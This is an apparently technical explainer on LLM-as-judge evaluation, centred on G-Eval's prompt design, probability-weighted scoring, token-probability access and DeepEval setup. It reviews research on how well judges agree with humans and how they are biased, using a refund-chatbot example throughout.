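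GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics. Zheng and colleagues had it compare two weak models' answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 judgments, it accepted a wrong answer as correct. The failures fell to 6 when they prompted it to solve the problem itself before judging, and to 3 when they gave it a reference solution.

The reference was GPT-4's own answer, written earlier in a separate call, so it gave the judge no new knowledge. But GPT-4 had written it without the wrong answers in the prompt. In one example, a customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90. GPT-4 got the correct total of $280 when asked on its own. When it judged an answer of $295, it listed the same three amounts but added them up to $295. Having the judge solve the problem before grading sometimes failed too, because the wrong answers were still in the prompt and GPT-4 copied their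 mistakes.

Twenty judgments is a small sample, and current models no longer get sums like this wrong. References still help with checking facts. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-32B compared answers with a reference and matched human labels of "correct" or "incorrect" in 92.7% of 300 cases. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) explains that references help because they tie the judgment to the facts of the case, so the judge relies less on what sounds plausible.

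Every correct solution to the book problem ends in $280, so any other total is an error. The refund reply has no single correct tone. If the reference reply opens with an apology and the judge is prompted to look for mistakes by comparison, it may count a missing apology as a mistake, even though experienced managers disagree about whether the reply needs one.

References can still help somewhat on open-ended tasks. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) measures how often a pointwise judge gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Adding a reference raised the average from 67.8% to 73.6% for eleven open models, but only from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On one of the five test sets, it lowered the stronger judges' result by a point. A reference seems to help weak judges most, perhaps because it shows them what a competent answer contains.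 For the refund reply, the company's record supplies the more important information, which is the date, without prescribing the wording.

### How current judges compare with people

Current judges closely match people when grading factual answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's labels for answers from four models matched those of human annotators in 90% to 93% of cases.

On open-ended work, model judges agree with people about as often as they did in 2023, even though the models are much stronger, probably because people's own disagreement limits how high agreement can go. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compare research proposals on qualities such as novelty and clarity. Two researchers ranked proposals on ten of the topics. With ties counted, each model agreed with a person in 64% to 65% of cases and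 gave the opposite verdict in 7% to 10%. The two researchers agreed with each other in only 44%. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a similar pattern for research reports, with 68% agreement between judge and expert and 58% between experts, although this result rests on ten pairs.

*Rating Roulette* (2025) returned to MT-Bench with newer models and found less favourable results for LLM judges. People agreed with each other 83% of the time, while the best judge, Qwen 3, agreed with them 72% of the time and GPT-4 67%. The GPT-4 figure is close to the original MT-Bench result with ties included, but the human figure is close to the original result with ties excluded, so part of the gap may come from how ties were handled.

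*AttuneBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict which replies people prefer in emotional conversations, which are the closest match to the refund case. The best of eleven models, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked 64.6% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Several strong models did worse than guessing, including GPT-5.4, whose rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.135 with people's. A company therefore can't assume that a capable model can predict which reply will calm a customer.

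LLM judges do even worse on creative writing. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by AI models. Human raters gave the two groups almost the same average for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The LLM judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5, so its creativity scores can't distinguish one AI story from another. On the human stories, its Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

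LLM judges do better at ranking whole systems than at scoring single responses. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked five models to say in one sentence what a teacher meant in an interview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as the judge, broadly followed the human ratings in how it compared the models, but its scores differed greatly from theirs in magnitude and often disagreed with them on individual excerpts. Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to screen out weak models but advise against replacing people with them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports similar results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on customer calls. Their relative assessments often followed human judgments, but their absolute scores did not, and they recorded far fewer safety problems than people did.

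Agreement among several LLM judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four models ranked 23 systems almost identically on Brazilian judicial exams, where official rubrics specified what a good answer contains. But human examiners interpreted the marking task for Thai bar exam essays in more than one way, and *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that 26 LLM judges converged on the majority's interpretation and missed the minority's. If two support managers disagree, a panel of models might likewise match one manager's judgments and give no sign of the other's view.

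### Comparing pairs or scoring one at a time

Pairwise judging usually comes slightly closer to human opinion. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tests both formats on nearly 4,900 records of subjective ratings. Pairwise comparison raised GPT-5.4's agreement with the order of the human ratings from 68.3% to 70.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 68.5% to 70.6%. On other ratings in the same data, the gain ranged from zero to four percentage points.

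A judge's scores can also conflict with its pairwise choices. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B score answers from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs. In 23% of pairs, the judge preferred the answer it had scored lower or preferred one of two answers it had scored equally. They attribute these conflicts mainly to the coarse scale, which gives answers of different quality the same score. The pairwise choices also contradicted one another in 15% of the small groups of answers they checked, where the preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) or the ties were inconsistent.

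Pairwise judges are also easier to sway with style than judges that score each answer separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of MT-Bench answers and rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrite reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on separate scores. In another test, both answers followed the formatting instructions equally well, so a tie was the right verdict. Separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%.

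A coarse scoring scale would produce both sets of results, because it hides both irrelevant flourishes and small real improvements. Pairwise comparison therefore suits two versions of a chatbot that write in a similar style. If one version sounds much more confident than the other, separate scores are safer, because a pairwise win may reflect only that confidence.

Pairwise results can also change with the judge model. *TIDES* (2026) compares an unmodified model with a version fine-tuned to write group conversations. Human evaluators preferred the unmodified model, as did GPT-5.4 in 72.5% of comparisons, but Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the fine-tuned version in 54.2%.

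## Building and running a G-Eval metric

G-Eval assesses one quality at a time and gives the judge a definition of that quality and instructions for assessing it. The direct prompt for the refund reply included neither for "quality". In G-Eval, the evaluator writes a task introduction and a criterion, a model drafts evaluation steps from them, and the judge fills in a form with only a score.

### The original coherence prompt

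Liu and colleagues rated the coherence of the SummEval summaries with a prompt that begins by explaining the task: the judge will receive one summary of a news article and must rate it on one metric. This opening also includes an instruction to keep the document open while reviewing, which makes sense only for a person, so the wording probably comes from guidelines for human raters.

Next, the criterion sets a scale of 1 to 5 and defines coherence much as SummEval does, adding that a summary should be more than a heap of related facts.

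To obtain the evaluation steps, Liu and colleagues added the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let the model continue. It produced three:

1. Read the article and identify its main topic and key points.
2. Compare the summary with the article, checking whether it covers the main topic and key points and presents them in a clear and logical order.
3. Assign a coherence score from 1 to 5, based on the criterion.

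The finished prompt contains the introduction, the criterion, the steps, the article and the summary. It ends with a form marked "scores ONLY" and the word "Coherence:" followed by a blank, so the model should write the score next. Each criterion has its own prompt, so G-Eval uses four prompts for each SummEval summary.

Liu and colleagues call the steps a "chain of thought", a term that usually refers to the reasoning a model writes about a particular problem before answering it. Here, the model drafts the steps before seeing any summary, and the same three steps then apply to all 1,600 summaries in the collection. The judge writes no analysis of the individual summary because the form allows only a score. In their prompt for rating how engaging a chatbot's reply is, the last step is to give a brief explanation, but the form still allows only scores.

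Later versions of G-Eval, such as Kiln's, often include per-item reasoning. In *G-Eval Simply Explained*, Vongthongsri describes G-Eval as having the model answer each step with yes, no or unsure and the program weight those answers, whereas the original method weights whole scores.

The second coherence step includes checking whether a summary covers the key points, but SummEval rates that separately, as relevance. A well-organised summary that leaves out an important fact could therefore lose marks for coherence. A model drafting steps can widen a criterion in this way, so the evaluator should read the steps before using them.

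### A tone metric for the refund reply

Code can check the refund date, so the judge needs to score only the tone. The two support managers disagree about whether to open with an apology, and the criterion has to say whether that choice affects the score. Here is one possible prompt, with steps such as a model might draft:

> You will see a customer's conversation with a company and a proposed reply to the latest message. Rate the reply on tone only.
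>
> Criterion: Tone (1–5). How well the manner of the reply suits this customer at this point in the conversation. If the customer has asked before, the reply should take account of that, answer without delay and avoid cheerful stock phrases. It may open with an apology or with the answer.
>
> Steps:
>
> 1. Read the conversation. Note how often the customer has asked and how annoyed they seem.
> 2. Read the proposed reply and check whether it takes account of the earlier messages.
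> 3. Look for phrases likely to irritate this customer, such as false cheerfulness or advice to be patient.
> 4. Rate the tone from 1 to 5 according to the criterion.
>
> Conversation: {conversation}
>
> Proposed reply: {reply}
>
> Evaluation form (score only). Tone:

A model's first draft of the evaluation steps might well include "Check that the refund date is correct." The evaluator should delete this step because the judge doesn't have the company's record, and a reply with the wrong date would lose marks for tone as well as failing the separate date check.

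The criterion numbers the two ends of the scale but doesn't describe them. In their prompt for scoring how engaging a reply is, Liu and colleagues describe each of the three levels, from generic and dull to very interesting.

### From probabilities to a score

Liu and colleagues found two problems with using the number the judge writes in the form directly as the score. On some tasks, the judge gives one number most of the time, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. It also tends to give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Many outputs therefore receive the same score, although some are better than others.

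Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. At the blank in the form, those tokens include the possible scores. With p(*s*) for the probability of score *s*, the G-Eval score is:

score = Σ over all scores *s* of p(*s*) × *s*

Suppose the tone judge assesses two new replies, A and B, and gives these probabilities:

| Reply | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
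|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 3 | 3.35 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.70 |

For A, the sum is 0.05 × 2 + 0.55 × 3 + 0.40 × 4 = 3.35. For B, it is 0.35 × 2 + 0.60 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.70. A judge that output only its most likely score would give both replies a 3. The weighted score separates them because the second most likely score was 4 for A and 2 for B. With a pass mark of 3, the company would send both replies using the most likely scores, but only A using the weighted ones.

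Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a football story. In the article, Paul Merson restarts a row with the player Andros Townsend, who had come on as a substitute with seven minutes left. The summary wrongly describes Merson as the substitute. The most likely coherence score is 3, but lower scores also have substantial probability, so the weighted score is 2.59.

The average can also hide a split between high and low scores. If the judge gives a probability of 0.5 to a score of 1 and 0.5 to a score of 5, the weighted score is 3, the same as if it had given a probability of 1 to a score of 3. A company that stores the separate probabilities can find such cases and show them to a person.

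Programs usually receive the probabilities as natural logarithms, called logprobs. A logprob of −0.60 means a probability of exp(−0.60), or about 0.55. Some of the probability may belong to tokens that aren't scores, such as the first word of an explanation. If these took 10% for reply A, the sum would fall from 3.35 to about 3.02, even though the three scores' relative probabilities hadn't changed. Kiln's code prevents this by dividing the sum by the total probability of the valid scores, which restores 3.35.

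Some models write "10" as two tokens, "1" and "0". On a scale that goes up to 10, a program that reads only the first token could treat a perfect score as a 1. A scale of 1 to 5 avoids this problem.

### Estimating hidden probabilities by sampling

GPT-4 didn't return token probabilities when Liu and colleagues ran their tests, so the researchers estimated the probabilities by having the model answer each prompt 20 times at temperature 1 and counting how often each score came up. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, and at 1 the model chooses each token as often as its probability indicates. For reply A, a typical sample would contain one 2, eleven 3s and eight 4s, which average 3.35.

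Single scores for reply A have a standard deviation of 0.57, so the average of 20 has a standard error of 0.57/√20, meaning it typically differs from the true weighted score by about 0.13. The estimate for reply B is about equally uncertain. Because the gap between the two is 0.65, 20 samples will almost always put them in the right order. If the gap were 0.2, the order would be wrong about one time in eight. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, or 80 here.

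The temperature matters as much as the number of samples. At 0, the model always chooses the most likely token, so both replies would score 3 on all 20 samples. Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts*, which describes a reworked version of G-Eval, gives the sampling temperature as 2 instead of 1. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, so at 2 the expected averages for A and B would be 3.26 and 2.77, and the gap would shrink from 0.65 to 0.49. Two teams that both took 20 samples could report different scores for the same reply if they used different temperatures.

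Asking the model to write out its own probabilities worked badly in the largest test of the idea, though it seems cheaper than sampling. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate 96,800 journal articles on the four-point scale of a British research assessment. They compared its scores with the average official score of each article's department, because the assessors had destroyed the individual article scores. When they asked for a table of each score's percentage likelihood, the correlation fell substantially. Weighting by the actual token probabilities raised the correlation slightly and cost less than comparable methods that repeat the prompt.

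### Which models return token probabilities

Access to token probabilities depends on the model and its settings. Many current models can reason, meaning they write an analysis, often hidden from the user, before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings that request token probabilities unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two can't supply the probabilities that G-Eval needs.

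The same rule applies to the temperature setting, so an evaluator using GPT-6 Astra as the judge can still send a prompt 20 times and average the scores, but can't choose how randomly the model samples. The average also means something slightly different, because each run produces a new analysis as well as a new score, and the scores vary partly because the reasoning does. Token probabilities taken after a single analysis would miss that variation. If the analysis ended with "this deserves a 3", almost all the probability would fall on 3, and the weighted score would be close to 3.

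Even a model that officially returns token probabilities may not return enough of them for G-Eval. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the probability of the token they had generated, but the last three produced a server error when a user requested two or more of the most likely tokens. GPT-5.4 later handled a request for 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. G-Eval needs the probabilities of the alternative scores. If the model returns only the 0.55 probability of reply A's 3, there is no way to determine whether the other 0.45 belongs to higher or lower scores.

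Requiring a fixed output format can cause a similar problem. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports that GPT-5.1 returned token probabilities for ordinary text but an empty list when it had to follow a JSON schema, a template for machine-readable output. GPT-4.1 returned the probabilities in both cases.

Access to token probabilities varies among other providers. Gemini, for example, exposed none when Thelwall and Yang wrote their article in 2025. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can read all its probabilities directly. For any other judge, the safest approach is to send one test prompt with the exact settings planned for the evaluation and check that the response includes the alternative tokens and their probabilities.

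Kiln stops with an error if token probabilities are missing. Comet's evaluation tool, Opik, requests probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, but its default judge is GPT-5 nano, and a developer in the first thread lists the original GPT-5 series among the models that reject such requests. Anyone who keeps that default should check whether the scores are weighted.

### Setting up a metric in DeepEval

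The best-known implementation of G-Eval is part of DeepEval, an open-source evaluation library from the company Confident AI. In DeepEval's documentation, the company reports that the library runs more than 10 million G-Eval metrics a day. Other companies' products also support DeepEval. Databricks, for example, documents how to call DeepEval's metrics from MLflow, a platform for building AI applications.

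To define a metric in DeepEval, the user names it, chooses the fields the judge will see, and supplies either a criterion or a list of evaluation steps, but not both. If the user supplies a criterion, DeepEval has a model draft the steps. The default judge is GPT-5.4.

Confident AI says its platform uses the criterion only to generate the steps and doesn't show it to the judge when scoring. In the original procedure, the judge sees both. In the refund case, the criterion allows a reply to open with either an apology or the answer. If the drafted steps leave that out, the judge won't see it and may mark down every reply that opens with the answer.

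The available fields include the input, the actual output, an expected output and any documents the system retrieved. DeepEval recommends including only the fields that the criterion or the steps mention, because irrelevant context makes the scores worse. The tone metric needs the conversation and the reply but not the company's record.

The judge scores on a scale of 0 to 10, and the software divides the result by 10 to give users a score from 0 to 1. Users can also split the scale into bands that don't overlap and describe each one. In DeepEval's example for professional conduct, 0 to 2 means rude or dismissive in at least one turn, 3 to 6 means mostly professional with occasional lapses, 7 to 9 means professional throughout with minor informality, and 10 means flawless.

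An output passes if its score is at least 0.5, unless the user sets another threshold. This default splits the second band above. A conversation with occasional lapses passes if the judge gives it a 5 and fails if the judge gives it a 4, although both scores have the same description. To accept only conversations that were professional throughout, a user would need a threshold between the second and third bands. Weighted scores can fall between 6 and 7, so 0.65 is a sensible choice.

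In strict mode, the judge gives 1 for a perfect output and 0 for anything else, and the threshold becomes 1. This suits a requirement such as never revealing another customer's details, but it works less well for tone, because few replies are perfect and the score can't show whether a new version of the chatbot is closer to perfect.

According to an older version of its documentation, DeepEval weights scores by default, except when the user supplies a custom model. The judge gives whole numbers from 0 to 10, so unweighted final scores can only be multiples of 0.1. If fifty different replies all score exactly 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, the weighting probably isn't working.

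### Conversations and agents

DeepEval's ordinary G-Eval metric evaluates one input and one output. A separate version for conversations gives the judge the whole exchange and returns a single score with a reason. It suits qualities that depend on several turns, such as whether the chatbot remembers what the customer said or recovers after a bad reply.

This version scores the conversation as a whole. If the refund company's chatbot gives two rude replies and then an excellent third one, the conversation may still get a low score. To decide whether to send the third reply, the company should use the ordinary metric and put the earlier messages in the input field. The conversation version is better for reviewing finished conversations at the end of the week.

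If the user chooses no fields, DeepEval judges the whole trajectory of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps. The judge receives every call to a model, tool or search system, with its inputs and outputs. A company could use this to check whether its chatbot looked up the right order and whether the date in the reply matches the one in the order record. A judge that receives only the final message can't determine whether a correct date came from the record or from a guess.

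### Keeping the evaluation steps fixed

When a user supplies only a criterion, DeepEval drafts new evaluation steps on every run. Language models rarely write the same text twice, so the steps may check for an apology on Monday and for brevity on Tuesday. The reply "The refund arrives on Friday" would then score low on Monday and high on Tuesday. Each run uses the same steps for every reply, so scoring more replies doesn't average out the difference. If a company updated its chatbot between the two runs, it couldn't tell how much of the change in scores came from the update.

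Fixed steps remove this source of drift. DeepEval's advice is to start with a short criterion, inspect the steps the model drafts, and supply those steps directly in later runs. Vongthongsri adds that a user can correct one step without changing the others. For example, if the judge keeps marking down replies that open with the date, the user can add a sentence to the relevant step and score the same replies again.

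Confident AI recommends using the steps only to guide the judge's analysis and defining each score in the bands, because mixing the two gives worse results. The original coherence prompt doesn't follow this advice, as its third step restates the scale.

Even with fixed steps, a judge's scores can vary from run to run, and they may shift when the provider updates the model or the evaluator updates the software. The release notes in DeepEval's *2026* (2026) list two corrections from November that could change scores. Version 4.3.3 corrected the weighting of scores that a model splits into several tokens, and version 4.3.4 fixed a bug that could return stored scores from an old rubric after a user had changed it. Evaluators who want to compare scores from different months should therefore record the steps, bands, judge model and software version with every result.

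Confident AI describes G-Eval as "extremely reliable" and claims that scores stay within 0.02 over ten or more runs. The company sells evaluation software, and it doesn't name the judge, the metric or the outputs behind this figure. Even if the figure holds, it measures only repeatability, and a judge can give the same wrong score every time. DeepEval's documentation also describes G-Eval as having "human-like accuracy", which users can test only by comparing its scores on their own outputs with human ratings.

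### Comparing with an expected answer

Liu and colleagues designed G-Eval as a reference-free metric, and the tone metric uses it that way. But the most common G-Eval metric in DeepEval, answer correctness, compares the actual output with a reference (the expected output), so evaluators who use it still have to write references.

In the documentation's three-step version, the judge checks whether the facts in the two texts contradict each other, penalises missing details heavily, and accepts vague language and differences of opinion. Unlike BLEU and ROUGE, a competent judge that knows it is Sunday should accept "expect your money back by friday" and reject the reply with the added "not". Someone still has to update the expected output when the date changes.

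The steps are short, but they need careful wording. In DeepEval's example, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and the question is who ran up the tree. The expected answer is the cat, but the actual answer is that it depends and some people might say the dog. One judge could fail this answer for contradicting the expected one, while another could accept it as vague. Judges could also disagree about a refund reply such as "it should be with you soon". The company would probably want that reply to fail, so it would have to remove the permission for vague language from the steps.

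## What G-Eval's parts add to a direct prompt

Liu and colleagues report that G-Eval's scores, with GPT-4 as the judge, have an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of the SummEval summaries. When they asked GPT-4 only for a score, the correlation was 0.479. ROUGE reaches about 0.2 at best on the same ratings. Most of the improvement over ROUGE therefore comes from using a strong language model as the judge, and G-Eval's extra structure adds much less. Some of that structure needs almost no extra computation, but one part can multiply the number of model calls by twenty.

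### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes one part of a procedure to see how much worse the result becomes. Liu and colleagues ran three on SummEval with GPT-4. The first dropped the probability weighting, the second dropped the evaluation steps, and the third used a prompt requesting a score from 1 to 5, with no detailed introduction, criterion or steps.

| Version | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Published average | Mean of the four |
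|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full G-Eval | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| Without probabilities | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| Without evaluation steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| Bare request | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

The published averages differ from the plain means of the four criterion scores, which are in the last column. Using the plain means, the gain from the full structure is 0.071 instead of 0.035, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Either gain is small next to the gap of about 0.3 between a GPT-4 judge and ROUGE. The choice of model also matters more than the structure. Full G-Eval with GPT-3.5 averaged only 0.401, lower than GPT-4 with a bare request.

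The introduction and the criterion help most, judging by the plain means. Adding them to the bare request raised all four correlations, with the largest rise for consistency, from 0.421 to 0.493. A judge that isn't told to check the summary against the article might look for contradictions within the summary instead.

A criterion should matter even more for the refund reply. GPT-4 can interpret "fluency" fairly well without a definition, but the prompt must state that this company accepts replies that open with the date.

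With GPT-4, the steps and the probabilities each added between 0.01 and 0.02 to the average correlation with human ratings. SummEval has only 100 articles, and Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so differences that small could be due to chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* credits G-Eval's advantage over direct prompting to the probability weighting. That explanation fits GPT-3.5 better than GPT-4, since removing the probabilities lowered GPT-3.5's average correlation from 0.401 to 0.346.

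G-Eval with GPT-4 also did well on the other two collections. Its average Spearman correlation was 0.588 on Topical-Chat. On QAGS, it was 0.685 for the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 0.537 for the XSum summaries, where the correlations for ROUGE and BERTScore were close to zero. Liu and colleagues ran no ablations on these collections, so we can't tell how much of the performance came from G-Eval's structure and how much from GPT-4.

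### Why Kendall's τ moved the other way

Removing the probabilities lowered the average Spearman correlation but raised Kendall's τ from 0.418 to 0.446. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher τ to the many ties among unweighted scores.

A common version of the coefficient, τ-b, allows for ties. *C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, *D* the number they put in opposite orders, and *N* the number of all pairs. *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking:

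τ-b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *T*₁) × (*N* − *T*₂))

For the five refund replies, the made-up metric put two of the ten pairs in the wrong order, so τ was 0.6. Suppose the metric gave only whole numbers, scoring A, B and C at 4 and D and E at 3. Six pairs would then be in the right order, none in the wrong order and four tied, so τ-b would be 6/√(10 × 6), or 0.77.

The whole numbers are less informative because they no longer separate C from the two better replies. But they also hide the metric's two mistakes, which raises the formula's result. Spearman's ρ rises too, but only from 0.80 to 0.87.

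τ can therefore fall even if the averaged scores put most of the tied pairs in the right order. For a company choosing between two replies, that is still an improvement, since a tie gives it no help at all.

The bare request's τ (0.377) is low relative to its ρ, as in the other averaged versions, which suggests that its scores were also averaged over 20 answers. If so, Liu and colleagues never tested a bare request answered once, the method that takes the least computation.

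### Steps and explanations with ChatGPT

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with ChatGPT and added prompts that ask for an explanation. They averaged 20 answers in every condition, so differences between conditions reflect the wording of the prompt. The table shows Pearson correlations over all 1,600 SummEval summaries. Liu and colleagues calculated a correlation for each article's 16 summaries and averaged these correlations, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

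| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, score only (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| No steps, score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| No steps, free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| No steps, score then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| No steps, analysis then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

The generated steps raised the correlation with human ratings for coherence, consistency and relevance but lowered it for fluency, and all four differences were statistically significant. On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference for three qualities and lowered the correlation for groundedness from 0.358 to 0.311. Chiang and Lee point out that generated steps often just paraphrase the criterion, which would explain why they add so little.

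Asking for an explanation made a much larger difference. For coherence, G-Eval's prompt reached 0.450, compared with 0.635 for a prompt that had no steps but asked for an analysis before the score.

Better reasoning can't explain all of this gain, because scores given before the explanation also matched human ratings better than "score only" did. The free-answer prompt asked only how coherent or fluent the summary was on the scale. ChatGPT mostly replied with a bare number, as it did under "score only", but the correlation for consistency rose from 0.328 to 0.476. "Score only" may simply have been a poor instruction for this model. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its score picks one that is easier to justify, but they didn't test this.

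The G-Eval prompt was also more fragile. When Chiang and Lee added an opening instruction to act as a human annotator, its correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.308. The analysis-first prompt fell only from 0.635 to 0.589.

They also found problems in the material Liu and colleagues released. The fluency prompt used a scale of 1 to 3, while the human raters used a scale of 1 to 5 and quite different criteria. The released GPT-4 results for fluency came from a run without evaluation steps, and they couldn't reproduce the published correlations with the official code and data. In the original ablation, the generated steps appeared to help most with fluency, so the evidence for them is weaker than the ablation table suggests.

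### The average against the most likely score

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Victor Wang, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi compared the probability-weighted average with the single most likely score, using GPT-4o and three small open models as judges. Each test item was a pair of answers, one of which people preferred. A judge earned one point for favouring that answer and half a point for a tie. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and data.

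On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 such pairs, GPT-4o scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation. Using the average instead of the most likely score raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties. The most likely scores were tied in 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. In those pairs, the average was higher for the right answer 72% of the time, which accounts for 0.17 × 22, or 3.7, of the 4 percentage points.

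When Wang, Zhang and Choi extended the scoring scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 20% of pairs, slightly more than on the shorter scale, perhaps because the model tends to give round numbers.

Long scales also make it more common for a score to be split across tokens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, with the open model Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, averaging over the first token would have turned an 85 into an 8 and rejected every response without producing an error.

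Averaging also makes a judge more consistent with itself. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B's separate scores conflicted with its pairwise choices in 23.3% of pairs, and that G-Eval's averaging reduced this to 15.8%. The full TrustJudge method, which also uses a 100-point scale and rescales the probabilities, reduced it only slightly further, to 14.9%. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 28.0% to 23.2% with G-Eval's averaging and to 22.6% with the full method.

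Part of this improvement comes simply from having fewer ties, because equal scores can count as a conflict and averaged scores are rarely equal. Fewer conflicts also don't prove that the scores match people's judgments more closely.

Thelwall and Yang's test on 96,800 research articles provides much more data in support of averaging. Weighting by token probabilities gave the strongest correlation in 24 of 34 fields, which together contained 98% of the articles. It did worst in the arts and humanities, where it was the best method in only three of ten fields. The percentages that GPT-4o-mini wrote in its answers did badly because they barely depended on the article. In the health and life sciences, more than half of the answers gave the same four figures (10%, 20%, 40% and 30%).

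Averaging can't correct a judge that favors one number. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that, on a scale of 2 to 6, small Llama models mostly gave summaries a 4 for coherence, while Qwen 2.5 models tended to give a 2. Each judge's average scores can still rank the summaries, but how high those scores are depends on the model.

### Whether the judge should reason about each output

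Wang, Zhang and Choi also asked their judges for a brief explanation before each score. These explanations often made the scores less accurate, which seems to contradict Chiang and Lee. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench when the judge scored each answer separately.

| Judge | Score used | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Most likely | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | Average | 88.0% | 87.4% |
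| Llama-3.1-8B | Most likely | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average | 79.3% | 72.7% |

Across all the scoring tests, the average was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning narrows the spread of the probabilities, so the average carries less information. On a 0-to-1 scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

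Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers obtained the scores. Chiang and Lee sampled 20 complete answers, each with its own analysis, and averaged the scores. If twelve analyses ended in a 3 and eight in a 4, the average would be 3.4. Wang, Zhang and Choi generated one analysis per judgment and read the score probabilities that followed it. They note that they didn't test averaging over many analyses.

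The models and tasks also differed. In Chiang and Lee's study, ChatGPT did badly when told to give only a score, so it had a lot of room to improve. GPT-4o did much better without reasoning, and adding reasoning changed its average accuracy by less than a percentage point. The large losses in accuracy were in small models. Chiang and Lee also compared scores for one defined quality with graded human ratings, whereas the later study tested which of two answers people preferred overall.

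*SEEval* (Wu, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compares the two ways of reading the score more directly, because it uses the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, for both. It also introduces a method of the same name, in which the judge first explains the task and the criterion in its own words. This explanation then becomes part of the prompt for every output. Like G-Eval's steps, it requires only one extra call per criterion. The table gives average Spearman correlations.

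| Method | SummEval, one answer | SummEval, 20 answers | Topical-Chat, one answer | Topical-Chat, 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.556 |
| Analysis then score | 0.496 | 0.530 | 0.640 | 0.649 |
| SEEval | 0.524 | 0.528 | 0.655 | 0.652 |

On SummEval, writing an analysis before scoring gained only 0.009 over G-Eval with one sampled answer, but 0.046 with 20. This fits the idea that reasoning helps most when the final score averages over several analyses. But on Topical-Chat, analyzing first gained 0.060 even with one answer, so sampling can't be the whole explanation. In Wu and colleagues' printed examples, the G-Eval output also includes an explanation, but after the score. Their comparison may therefore mainly measure the effect of explaining before the score rather than after it.

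The effect of analysing first also varied between models. With single answers, analysing first raised the correlations on both collections for Mistral Large 2 and lowered both for Command R+. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it made no difference on SummEval and lowered the correlation on Topical-Chat.

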